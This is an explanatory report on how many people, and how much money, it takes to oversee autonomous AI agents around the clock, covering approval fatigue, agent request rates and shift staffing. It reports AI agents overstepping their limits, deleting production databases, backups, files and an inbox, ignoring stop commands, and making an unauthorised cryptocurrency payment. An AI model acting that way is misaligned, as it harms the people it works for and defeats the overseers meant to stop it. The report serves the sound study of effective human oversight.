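# Staffing and cost of continuous human oversight for deployed autonomous AI agents

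## What does it mean to oversee an AI agent that runs all day and night?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, over many steps without a person dictating each one. Human oversight means approving, watching, correcting or stopping agents, and a person whose job is to do this is an overseer. Much of the work consists of responding to requests for a decision, sent by an agent or the software around it. An overseer who decides on single requests is a reviewer. Agents can run through nights, weekends and holidays, but overseeing them during those hours requires people working paid shifts. Anyone who deploys a fleet of agents therefore has to work out how many overseers to employ and how much work each can take on before they start to miss dangerous actions.

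Microsoft sells an agent that maintains cloud servers, Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent, and illustrates it with an incident at 3:47 a.m. A monitoring service raises an alert about high memory use on a production system. The agent acknowledges the alert, finds that memory use has climbed to 94 percent over two hours, finds no recent software release that could explain it, and retrieves a record of an earlier incident that a restart fixed. It then posts a recommendation to restart, with Approve and Deny buttons. Microsoft describes the agent as handling all this "while you sleep", but in its approve-first mode a person must approve the restart. Only the agent's administrators can do this, so the memory problem remains until one of them is awake to respond.

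A restart takes a service down for perhaps a minute. Deleting data can do more lasting harm, and Microsoft blocks this agent from running delete commands. Not every agent has such a block. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses, deleted the production database and then the backups. The founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds and the agent did not ask for confirmation (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*). Two days later, Crane confirmed that the company had recovered its data, but the outage had lasted more than 30 hours.

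Customers can also let the agent handle the 3:47 incident without a person. In an October 2025 update, Microsoft promised that by default its agent would never change cloud resources without explicit human approval. Its current documentation keeps approval as the general default, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks, the parts most likely to run at night, start in an autonomous mode, where the agent acts first and reports later. Microsoft recommends requiring approval for production incidents. It also advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then switch the ones they consistently approve to autonomous mode. That is sensible if customers read the proposals, but the record would look the same if they approved every one without reading it.

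Running an agent continuously changes the overseer's job in several ways, most obviously in its hours. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, markets its maintenance agent as an "always-on, autonomous on-call engineer" and says agents of this class work for hours or days without constant intervention. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) cites a 25-hour run by the coding agent Codex. Such a run outlasts three eight-hour shifts, so the person who started it has probably gone home by the time it needs an answer. Someone who works 40 hours a week is away for the other 128, so if requests arrive evenly through the week, about three in four arrive while that person is away.

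Agents also act faster than people can read. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's complaint that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. Some of these actions cannot be undone. PocketOS recovered its data, but a television production may not recover its finished season if Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* is correct that an agent with access to the production server wiped it.

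### Four forms of oversight

In the most familiar form of oversight, the agent proposes an action and waits for a reviewer to approve it. The reviewer has to be reachable within whatever delay the task can tolerate, and then has to work out, without prior context, what the agent is doing and what the action would change. Approval also covers only the actions that the software routes to a person. Microsoft's approve-first mode requires approval for operations on cloud infrastructure, but the agent sends emails and chat messages on its own reasoning unless the customer adds further controls. How often the agent pauses for review depends on rules written beforehand. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype with three simulated applications, and it paused 1.3 times per run in the research assistant, 4.3 times in emergency response and 9.3 times in the supply chain. A script approved every request,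 so these figures measure interruptions, not how well a person would have judged.

An overseer can instead watch the agent as it works and interrupt when something looks wrong. This occupies one person for the whole shift, including the hours when nothing happens, and requires a stop control that works faster than the harm spreads. Boredom also makes it hard to stay alert. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Even an alert overseer has little chance of stopping a deletion that takes nine seconds.

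Answering an agent's questions takes a different kind of knowledge. The person supplies what the agent lacks, such as what the customer meant or whether an odd-looking database is still in use. Someone who knows the business can often answer quickly, but others may not be able to answer at all. This kind of oversight also depends on the agent stopping to ask. When Crane prompted the PocketOS agent for an explanation, it generated the sentence "I should have asked you first". Such text is poor evidence of why an agent acted, but it describes the omission accurately enough. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose a second trigger, in which the software that coordinates the agents can call for a person when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting cost, so that the request does not depend on one agent's judgement.

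Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is the easiest form of oversight to staff, because reviewers can read the logs during office hours. They need a complete record, the patience to find the harmful action among thousands of ordinary ones, and a way to repair the damage. Even a well-resourced developer can take months to notice misbehaviour. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents on OpenAI's disclosure page. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model made an unauthorised payment from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet on June 26, and the company found out in September. Some of these incidents, including the payment, happened during testing, so the list is a poor guide to how often deployed agents misbehave.

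### What makes oversight meaningful

Oversight of an AI agent is meaningful when a person sees a problem in time, understands it, has the power to stop it, and does so often enough to change outcomes. A company can put a named person in charge of an agent and still get no protection. Suppose an agent that manages servers and can delete data proposes at 3:47 a.m. to free disk space by removing an old storage volume, which holds the only copy of three months of customer bookings. An engineer is on call and the log will record her decision, but neither fact ensures that she will see the proposal in time or understand what the volume holds.

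The person overseeing the agent may not see its request in time. It arrives in a chat channel while her phone is on silent, and the agent goes ahead after ten minutes without an answer. On another night she wakes, reads "remove unused volume" and agrees. She is prompt and conscientious, but she doesn't understand what she is approving because nothing in the message connects the volume with bookings.

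An overseer may also understand what an agent is doing and be unable to stop it. Something close to this happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that she had told her agent, OpenClaw, to confirm before acting, and then watched it delete her inbox. She was well qualified to oversee an agent and noticed the problem at once, but she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent ignored repeated commands to stop. Yue said it had lost her original instruction during context compaction, in which software condenses a long history so that the model can keep working. Sterz and colleagues call controls that only seem to influence a system "pseudo-options", and one of their examples is a stop button that does not work.

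The remaining failure is approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them, which is invisible on any single night. Our engineer has fallen into it after approving hundreds of harmless clean-ups. We call a request dangerous if a careful, informed reviewer would refuse it because it would cause serious harm. The catch rate is the share of dangerous requests that reviewers refuse. If her agents make ten dangerous requests in a year and she refuses three, the catch rate is 30 percent, and she has approved the other seven.

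This definition is close to the one that Sterz and colleagues drew from philosophy, psychology and law. They consider an overseer effective if and only if she has causal power over the system, epistemic access to the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms. Causal power is the power to stop the system, and epistemic access covers both noticing and understanding. The last two conditions concern the person. An exhausted reviewer lacks self-control, and one whose bonus depends on throughput may lack fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses the same conditions and adds that motivating, satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely.

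An overseer can meet all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions at nine in the evening and fail two of them by four in the morning. To make staffing decisions, an employer needs to know both what the conditions are and how often overseers fail to meet them across thousands of requests. Sterz and colleagues accept that effectiveness comes in degrees but leave open how much is enough. A company could use the catch rate to put that question in measurable terms.

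### Design or effort?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that asking an overseer to try harder when she misses something puts the burden in the wrong place. Vendors and policymakers tell users to audit, review and double-check what agents do, but Mitchell and colleagues consider the tools for doing so virtually absent. The user is expected to police the agent while pursuing a goal of her own. The reasoning traces, tool calls and changing plans she would need to check are long and scattered, and they arrive faster than she can read them. She may not even be able to find out why the agent picked one tool over another.

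Mitchell and colleagues' central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is for the rare moment when the system fails. They think that agents repeat this pattern and may add a feedback loop, in which a tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads fluently, and the developer counts the approval as a success and trains on it. Later versions would then produce more confident summaries that are easier to skim, and so even easier to approve without thought.

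Developers could have the reviewer record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, hold consequential steps until someone explicitly verifies them, and group related actions so that she can judge them together. Employers could rotate reviewers, enforce breaks, split long tasks across shifts, and keep people practising the underlying work without AI. They could also separate the reviewer from anyone who gains when the agent's output is approved, and plant known errors to see whether she catches them. Rotations, breaks and second reviews all require extra staff.

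Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while a plan is unfolding. The second objection is that better explanations will fix the problem. They partly agree, but say that explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust, and don't help someone at the end of a long session. The third is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on the approvals of worn-out reviewers could make matters worse.

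The argument about design seems to me clearly right, and the incidents above support it. Yue had no stop button that worked from her phone, and diligence could not have given her one. A disputed case at Amazon also supports the argument. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, described a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes and it opted to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and says that any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. By Amazon's account, the fault lay in what somebody had permitted in advance. Part of the remedy was mandatory peer review for production access, which involves a second person before the action is taken.

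The claim that overseeing agents weakens people's ability to oversee them is less well supported. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment. They rely on older research into automation, studies of people who use AI to write essays or code, and developers' reports of their own boredom, and they present the training loop as a possibility. I would not be surprised if they were right, but an employer should plan around the design problem now and treat the decay of skill as a risk to measure.

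### An example fleet

The staffing arithmetic uses one example throughout, a fleet of 200 agents that run at all hours. Each agent needs a human decision every two hours on average, and each decision takes a reviewer three minutes. These figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic clear, not data from an actual company. Real agents may need decisions far more or less often.

Together the 200 agents make 100 requests an hour. At three minutes each, those requests take five hours to review, which adds up to 2,400 requests and 120 hours of reviewing a day. The three minutes have to cover reading the request, understanding it and deciding. If reviewers stopped to check what was on each storage volume before letting an agent delete it, and the average rose to six minutes, each hour's requests would take ten hours to review.

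## How much human attention do AI agents ask for?

The example fleet's workload depends on assumed values for how often each agent needs a human decision and how many minutes each decision takes. Companies that run agents rarely publish either number, so the best evidence comes from studies that measured similar quantities, mostly among programmers who use coding agents.

### How often agents stop and people step in

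The most detailed data are in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. The researchers used Claude Code's records to follow whole sessions. They also sampled 998,481 single actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. This sample covers many more kinds of work, but doesn't show how one action led to the next. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting the material themselves, so a Claude model classified it.

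A turn in Claude Code begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In early October 2025, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026 that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes, and it then fell slightly. Most of this work therefore happens in short bursts with a person close by, and very little of it resembles an agent running alone overnight.

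By default, Claude Code at the time asked permission before running a command or changing a file, but users could switch to full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 previous sessions did this in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 did it in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions, which suggests they were still paying attention.

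Both rates can rise together because interrupting replaces approval as the way to correct the agent. A user who approves every step can refuse a bad command at the prompt, so she has little reason to interrupt. Once she turns the prompts off, she can correct the agent while it works only by interrupting. Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign of active monitoring, but allows that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. Active monitoring seems a fair reading of the turns people interrupted. For the other 91 percent, the data don't show whether the user watched and was satisfied or wasn't watching. Employers have to pay for monitoring time whether or not it leads to an interruption, and a count of interruptions leaves out most of that time.

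Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures can't be converted to an hourly rate without the length of a session, and Anthropic's staff probably know the agent's weaknesses better than most customers do.

The reasons the agent stops on its own matter for deciding whom to hire. Only 11 percent of these stops were for approval or confirmation. In 35 percent the agent offered a choice between approaches, in 13 percent it asked for clarification of a vague request, and in 12 percent it lacked a password or other access. A night-shift reviewer who had never seen the project could handle few of these well.

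*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs, provides an outside check on Anthropic's figures. Its median Claude Code turn was shorter, at about 20 seconds, and one turn in a thousand lasted more than 55 minutes. Users interrupted 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, whereas in *SWE-chat* it asked in only about 3 percent of turns. The *SWE-chat* volunteers are early adopters, and the two teams may have counted different things as a question. After roughly 46 percent of prompts, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure once it had finished, which interruption rates don't include.

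There is less evidence about agents used outside programming. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 86 systems in production or pilot use, in fields that included banking and corporate services. Of the 60 systems with an answer on this point, 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent ran for fewer than five. The teams deliberately kept these runs short because they could not otherwise make the agents reliable enough. Of 31 systems, 74 percent relied on people to evaluate the output, though that figure includes checks during development as well as live review.

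Ten steps can take ten seconds or an hour, so MAP doesn't give an hourly rate either. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks. They finished collecting data in November 2025, and developers may well have loosened the limits since. Still, the ten-step figure roughly agrees with Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Each human prompt in those sessions set off about ten actions on average, with five for novices and twelve for experts.

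### What an approval rate can prove

Permission prompts are the closest thing in these data to the requests a reviewer would handle. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent by August. Anthropic doesn't say whether the two figures cover comparable users, so the rise may not be a trend.

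Anthropic suspects that many people approve requests by reflex, but an approval rate can't show whether they do. If 1,000 requests include one dangerous one, a perfect reviewer refuses only that one and approves 99.9 percent. A careless reviewer who refuses 30 harmless requests and approves the dangerous one has a lower approval rate, 97 percent, despite missing the only danger. Measuring how often reviewers catch dangerous requests requires knowing which requests are dangerous, so Anthropic planted some in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

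At a 97 percent approval rate, reviewers approve about 32 requests for each one they refuse. They can have stopped at most 30 dangerous requests in every 1,000, even if every refusal was correct.

Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presented before starting work, about 13 times the rate for permission prompts. They may reject a plan as a matter of taste, so this doesn't mean they are 13 times better at spotting danger in plans. It does show that people make real decisions when the same tool asks about something they care about. In the 400,000 sessions, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Permission prompts are mostly about how to do the work, which people have already largely left to the agent.

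Many users avoid the prompts. An allow-rule is a standing setting that lets matching commands run without asking. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. Anthropic counted 5 percent who allowed every shell command and another 43 percent whose rules let any program in a language such as Python run, which is nearly as permissive. Some 62 percent had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. The 97 percent therefore describes only the requests that still reached users. Since August, new sessions on most of Anthropic's plans have by default sent such requests to an automated reviewer, which allows or blocks actions in place of a person.

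People's accounts of their own habits are consistent with this. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

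In a survey of 203 developers, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*) found that 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, so warning staff about the danger is unlikely to be enough.

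### How long checking takes

Software companies keep good records of code review, in which a colleague checks a proposed change (a pull request) before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

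The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The company relied on automated review for much of the rest. He et al. found no sudden drop in quality, judging by how often developers reversed a change or followed it with a fix, though they note that these measures miss outages and slow decay. For staffing, the most useful result is the flat number of commented reviews, which suggests that careful attention stayed about constant while demand rose, and that the extra requests got lighter review.

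*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports the opposite trend in public projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Among projects with agent-written pull requests, the share that accepted all of them without review fell from 34 percent in May 2025 to 13 percent in February 2026. These projects had no management target to meet, which may partly explain why the trends differ.

The studies also differ on speed. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests on GitHub were generally accepted faster than people's, though the difference was negligible. The company comparison is probably the better guide to how much harder AI-written code is to review, because it accounted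 for size and agents' changes on GitHub were smaller on average.

The time a pull request stays open doesn't show how much attention people gave it, since it can sit untouched overnight and then take four minutes to read. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that agents' performance fixes took a median of 1.2 hours to be accepted and 24.3 hours to be rejected. One agent, Devin, closed most of its slowest rejected pull requests itself under an inactivity rule, often with no human reply.

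A study cited by Wu and colleagues measured attention more directly, for an older kind of tool. Programmers spent about a fifth of their time verifying suggestions from Copilot, which completes code as they type. Those suggestions arrived in small pieces on the user's own screen. Wu and colleagues' own respondents mostly reported a lighter workload with agents, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding.

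### Two numbers for a staffing plan

A staffing plan depends on how many requests agents make per agent-hour (one agent working for one hour) and how many minutes of attention each request takes. Published figures allow rough estimates of the request rate.

Anthropic describes developers facing "dozens or hundreds" of permission decisions a day, and its average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with the tool, or four hours per working day. If that means 40 to 200 decisions a day, and each developer runs one agent at a time, the rate is 10 to 50 an hour. An agent that sends only its own questions would send 2.4 to 5.4 an hour, based on Baumann and colleagues' finding that agents ask questions in 3 percent of turns and on median turn lengths of 45 and 20 seconds. This estimate is probably too high, because a few very long turns pull the average above the median. OpenAI reports that its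 Codex agent stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often with an automated reviewer than with manual approval. Applying that ratio to the rate of 10 to 50 decisions an hour gives one request every 4 to 20 hours.

| What reaches a person | Requests per agent-hour | Requests an hour from 200 agents | Hours of reviewing each hour, at three minutes a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action that needs permission | 10 to 50 | 2,000 to 10,000 | 100 to 500 |
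| Only the agent's own questions | 2.4 to 5.4 | 480 to 1,080 | 24 to 54 |
| Example fleet (assumed) | 0.5 | 100 | 5 |
| Only what an automated reviewer leaves to people | 0.05 to 0.25 | 10 to 50 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

The estimates of how much human attention agents need vary by a factor of 1,000, mostly because of differences in the rules about which actions need a person, which a company can choose. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions appear irreversible, so a company that sent only those to a person would send about one action in 125.

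The time each request takes is harder to estimate. A developer who faces 50 prompts an hour has at most 72 seconds for each, even if she does nothing else. But Claude Code produces an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Three minutes is a reasonable guess within that range. The number of requests and the time spent on each also depend on each other. No company would hire enough people to spend three minutes on each of 10,000 requests an hour. Its reviewers would click through them faster or turn the prompts off, as Claude Code's users have done.

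No company appears to have published how many requests its unattended agents send per hour, how many arrive at night, or how long a reviewer looks at each one. Some indirect evidence exists for code, but most of it is missing for office work. A company could collect all this data from its own agents in a trial of a few weeks by recording when each request arrives, when a reviewer opens it, what else she opens to check it, and when she decides.

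## How many people does it take to keep one post filled?

Even if a trial shows that a company's agents rarely ask for a person, the company must still fill a post, meaning one seat that someone occupies at every hour. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee on a 40-hour week is paid for 2,080 of them. Filling the post would take 4.2 full-time employees if none of them ever took a holiday, fell ill or went to lunch.

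APCO (2005), the association of US emergency dispatch officials, subtracts those absences in a staffing workbook for 911 centres. Its sample dispatcher spends 144 hours a year on vacation and public holidays, 37 off sick, and 219 on lunch and other breaks, which leaves 1,680 hours at the console. Dividing the 8,760 hours in a year by 1,680 gives 5.2 people per post, so roughly one of the five covers for the others. APCO's online tool, *Determine Net Available Work Hours (NAWH)*, still uses this method.

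The sample includes no training time, although managers using the workbook are supposed to include it. Two weeks of training a year would cut the 1,680 hours to 1,600 and raise the number of people needed to 5.5. Without any training, each extra week of leave would add about 0.13 of a person, so if staff had five more weeks than APCO's dispatcher, the post would need 5.9 people.

If the outgoing reviewer stays 15 minutes at each of the three daily shift changes to explain what the agents are doing, filling the post takes 5.4 people instead of 5.2. Half-hour handovers raise that to 5.5.

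Turnover is harder to allow for. APCO multiplies the headcount by one plus the yearly turnover rate, so at 15 percent turnover its five consoles need 30 people instead of 26, or six per post. This assumes that each departure loses a full year of work. If a replacement could take over after three months, the adjustment would be about 4 percent, and each post would need 5.4 people. A full year is plausible for skilled work, though. Los Angeles hired 144 trainee emergency call-takers in 2024, and only 66 had fully qualified by early 2026, according to the City of Los Angeles (2026).

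### What other round-the-clock employers need

Virginia's prisons had been planning on 5.19 people per post, but consultants who recalculated the figure from three years of records arrived at 6.30 (CGL Companies, *Security Staff Assessment and Relief Factor Recalculation*, 2024). That implies each employee spends about 1,390 hours a year at the post. Officers averaged 376 hours of leave and 271 of training a year, and took an hour's break in each 12-hour shift. A company that budgeted for 5.2 people under Virginia's conditions would leave the post empty for about four hours a day.

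Much of the training time came from turnover. A new officer took 840 hours to start filling a post, including about 200 spent waiting for a place at the training academy. New-hire training, averaged over all officers, rose from 142 hours in 2021 to 248 in 2023. An employer with high turnover therefore needs more staff per post at a time when it is finding them hard to hire.

Fire crews need fewer people per post because each firefighter is contracted for more hours. In a presentation published by TFCA, firefighters are scheduled for 2,920 hours a year and lose 17.2 percent of that to leave, which works out to 3.62 people per post. This is a poor model for overseeing agents because firefighters can often rest between calls, while a reviewer with requests arriving all night can't.

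Security operations centres, where analysts watch computer networks for attacks, are probably the closest match in skills to AI agent oversight. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that 79 percent of these centres run around the clock, yet the most common size for a full team is two to ten people. At 5.2 people per post, ten people can't quite cover two posts, and five can't cover one without overtime. Many centres presumably cover nights with outside help or on-call staff.

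Approved jobs can also go unfilled. The International Academies of Emergency Dispatch's *Results of a Nationwide 911 Staffing Survey* (2023) found an average vacancy rate of about 25 percent in US 911 centres from 2019 to 2022. If a quarter of a post's 5.2 jobs were vacant, the remaining 3.9 people would each have to work about 11 extra hours a week to keep the post filled.

### Rosters for driverless vehicles

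In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who remotely advise their driverless vehicles. This work is more like agent oversight than prison guarding is, because at most of these companies the vehicle sends a request for help and a person responds. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks day and night, described 12-hour shifts (Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Three other companies also reported their remote staff's hours.

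| Company | Shifts | Breaks and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour day or night shifts, rotating between four days on, three off and three on, four off | Lunch and other breaks away from the workstation; time off for fatigue |
| Waymo | Typically nine hours, such as 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Staff can log out when tired, and the software reassigns their work |
| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of active work | Two 15-minute breaks and a 30-minute lunch; at most five days in a row |
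| May Mobility | Day shifts, the earliest starting at 7:45 a.m. and the latest ending at 6 p.m. | Ten minutes for every 75 worked, plus a 30-minute lunch |

Aurora's pattern averages 42 hours a week, so four people fill the 168 hours in a week if no one is absent. At APCO's absence rate, a post would take 5.0 people instead of 5.2. The company would pay each of them for 5 percent more hours, so it would save almost nothing. There would be only two handovers a day, but night shifts would be much longer, and tired reviewers may catch less.

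May Mobility's breaks add up to 80 minutes a shift, compared with about 55 in APCO's example. If an employer paid for all 80 minutes, filling one post would take 5.5 people. Waymo replied that it has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any given time. If that number is constant and their absences resemble those in APCO's example, Waymo and its vendors need about 365 people on the payroll.

The other three companies, Motional, Nuro and Zoox, gave no shift lengths. All seven were describing their own policies to a critic in Congress, and the replies don't show how often staff work longer than planned.

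### What one post costs

If each employee costs $100,000 a year, including overheads, keeping one post filled costs about $520,000 a year, or $59 an hour. The actual cost depends heavily on whom the company hires.

US wage statistics give a range of salaries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Public Safety Telecommunicators* lists median pay in May 2025 for emergency dispatchers and several related jobs, and the Bureau's *Information Security Analysts* covers the people who staff security operations centres. Employers also pay for insurance, pensions and payroll taxes. The Bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) reports that a full-time private-sector worker cost 54.00 dollars per hour worked in June 2026, including 36.97 dollars in wages and 4.40 dollars in paid leave. An annual salary already includes paid leave, so the remaining costs add about 31 percent to the salary.

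| Comparable job | Median salary | With overheads | One post, at 5.2 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representative | $44,770 | $58,000 | $304,000 |
| Emergency dispatcher | $53,040 | $69,000 | $360,000 |
| Power plant operator or dispatcher | $105,080 | $137,000 | $713,000 |
| Information security analyst | $129,180 | $169,000 | $877,000 |

The illustrative 100,000 dollars corresponds to a salary of about 77,000, between the dispatcher's and the power plant operator's. That may be too low for overseeing agents that run commands on company servers. Answering these agents' questions often requires knowing the project, so the job is closer to an analyst's than a dispatcher's.

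Night work usually costs extra, and an assumed premium of 10 percent on wages for a third of the hours would add about 13,000 dollars a year to the illustrative post. Motional trains its remote assistants for about 60 days, which at eight hours a day would cost 23,000 dollars in pay and overheads for each recruit. Virginia's 840 hours of training would cost 40,000 dollars. At 15 percent turnover a post loses 0.78 people a year, so training replacements would cost roughly 18,000 to 32,000 dollars a year, excluding recruiters' fees and the trainers' time. The night premium and replacement training bring the post's annual cost to about 550,000 to 565,000 dollars.

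For the illustrative reviewer, overtime costs about as much as hiring. An overtime hour costs about 55 dollars plus payroll taxes, while an hour at the post from a new employee costs about 60, because the employer also pays for the new person's leave, breaks and benefits. The TFCA presentation recommends hiring extra firefighters partly because overtime costs 1.5 times the hourly wage, but the better reason to hire is that overtime adds hours for people who are already tired.

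### The cost of a quiet night

A post costs the same whether requests are constant or rare. Two agents from the example fleet together make one request an hour, which takes three minutes to review. If the company kept one person on duty at all times for just these two agents, that person would be idle for the other 57 minutes, and each request would cost 59 dollars. The full fleet of 200 agents generates five hours of review work every hour, so it needs at least five posts. Five posts require 26 people and cost 2.6 million dollars a year, but only about three dollars a request. The fleet will need more than five posts to keep requests from waiting too long.

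APCO makes the same point about 911 centres, where somebody has to sit at the console even on a quiet Sunday and the idle minutes can't be moved to a busier shift. In its workbook, APCO also warns managers that hiring five people when the estimate is 5.2 is "building failure into the system", because the company will have to cover the missing hours with overtime or leave them uncovered.

The average of 5.2 people per post includes enough paid hours to cover breaks, but when the only reviewer on duty takes a break, nobody is there to take over. Some 911 centres call in police officers from the road to cover breaks. A company with one reviewer on duty would have to pause its agents, leave requests waiting, or put a second person on the shift.

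### Cheaper ways to cover the night

An on-call engineer costs less because the company pays her mainly to be reachable. Suppose staff cover a 40-hour office week in person, which takes 1.24 people and costs 124,000 dollars a year. They take turns on call for the other 6,680 hours of the year at an assumed five dollars an hour. Excluding pay for the calls themselves, the total is about 157,000 dollars, less than a third of the cost of a full post.

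This works only if requests are rare. The two agents above would wake her about once an hour, too often for anyone to tolerate for long. A deployment that made one request a day at a random time would interrupt her eight hours of sleep about one night in three. She would also need time to wake, log in and understand the request. If that takes 15 minutes, a slow memory leak can probably wait, but an outage that customers have noticed may be too urgent. Having her on call is also little use with agents that act without asking.

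Teams in several time zones can review in daylight, an arrangement security staff call "follow the sun". *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 14 percent of security operations centres work this way. The arrangement doesn't reduce the number of hours to fill. To fill one post, each of three sites would need 1.74 people, so a company would probably hire six people and manage them in three places. It would save on night premiums, and on wages if some sites are in countries with lower pay.

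About half of Waymo's remote assistants are in the Philippines, where it works through vendors. The median one-way delay between assistant and vehicle is 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 from Waymo's US centres, a difference that would not matter to someone taking three minutes to make a decision. Knowledge and trust matter more than this delay. Waymo reserves collisions and other complex emergencies for a senior team in the United States, and the other six companies told Markey that everyone assisting their US vehicles works in the US.

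Companies can spread the fixed cost by sharing a team. Ten small companies, each with one request an hour, would together occupy a reviewer for half of each hour. Each company's share would be 52,000 dollars a year, before the vendor's profit. Crowley lists round-the-clock monitoring among the functions that security centres most often outsource, sometimes only for nights and weekends, or for a first look before the vendor passes a case to the customer's own staff.

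A shared reviewer doesn't know each customer's business, so she could easily approve deleting the storage volume that holds the bookings. Waymo's software matches each request with an assistant certified for that type. An outsourced team could work similarly, refusing requests it doesn't understand and leaving them for the customer's staff to decide in the morning. A shared team can also run short of reviewers if one cloud outage sets off requests from all ten customers at once.

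Running the agents only in office hours takes 1.24 people per post and saves 396,000 dollars a year, but leaves the agents idle 76 percent of the time. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the value of the lost work. A post costs 59 dollars an hour, so with one post for two agents, cover outside office hours pays for itself only if each agent does more than 30 dollars' worth of work an hour. With five posts for 200 agents, the threshold is about 1.50 dollars.

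A company could also let agents work through the night until they need a person. In the example fleet, each agent asks for review every two hours on average, so nearly all 200 would be stuck by morning unless they had other tasks. Five reviewers would need at least two hours to clear about ten hours of waiting review work, and new requests would arrive as the agents restarted. Agents that mostly read and draft would lose less time because they could finish more before reaching a step that needs approval.

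Pausing is safe only if the agent can stop without leaving something half done. If no remote assistant answers, an Aurora truck is supposed to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The equivalent for an AI agent is to treat no answer as a refusal, and to finish or undo a database change before it waits. Zoox adjusts to workload rather than the time of day. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and can bring in more of them, move work to another centre, or reduce the number of robotaxis available. A company that did the same with agents could keep some running overnight, up to the number its reviewers on duty could handle.

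## How many people must be on duty so that requests do not wait too long?

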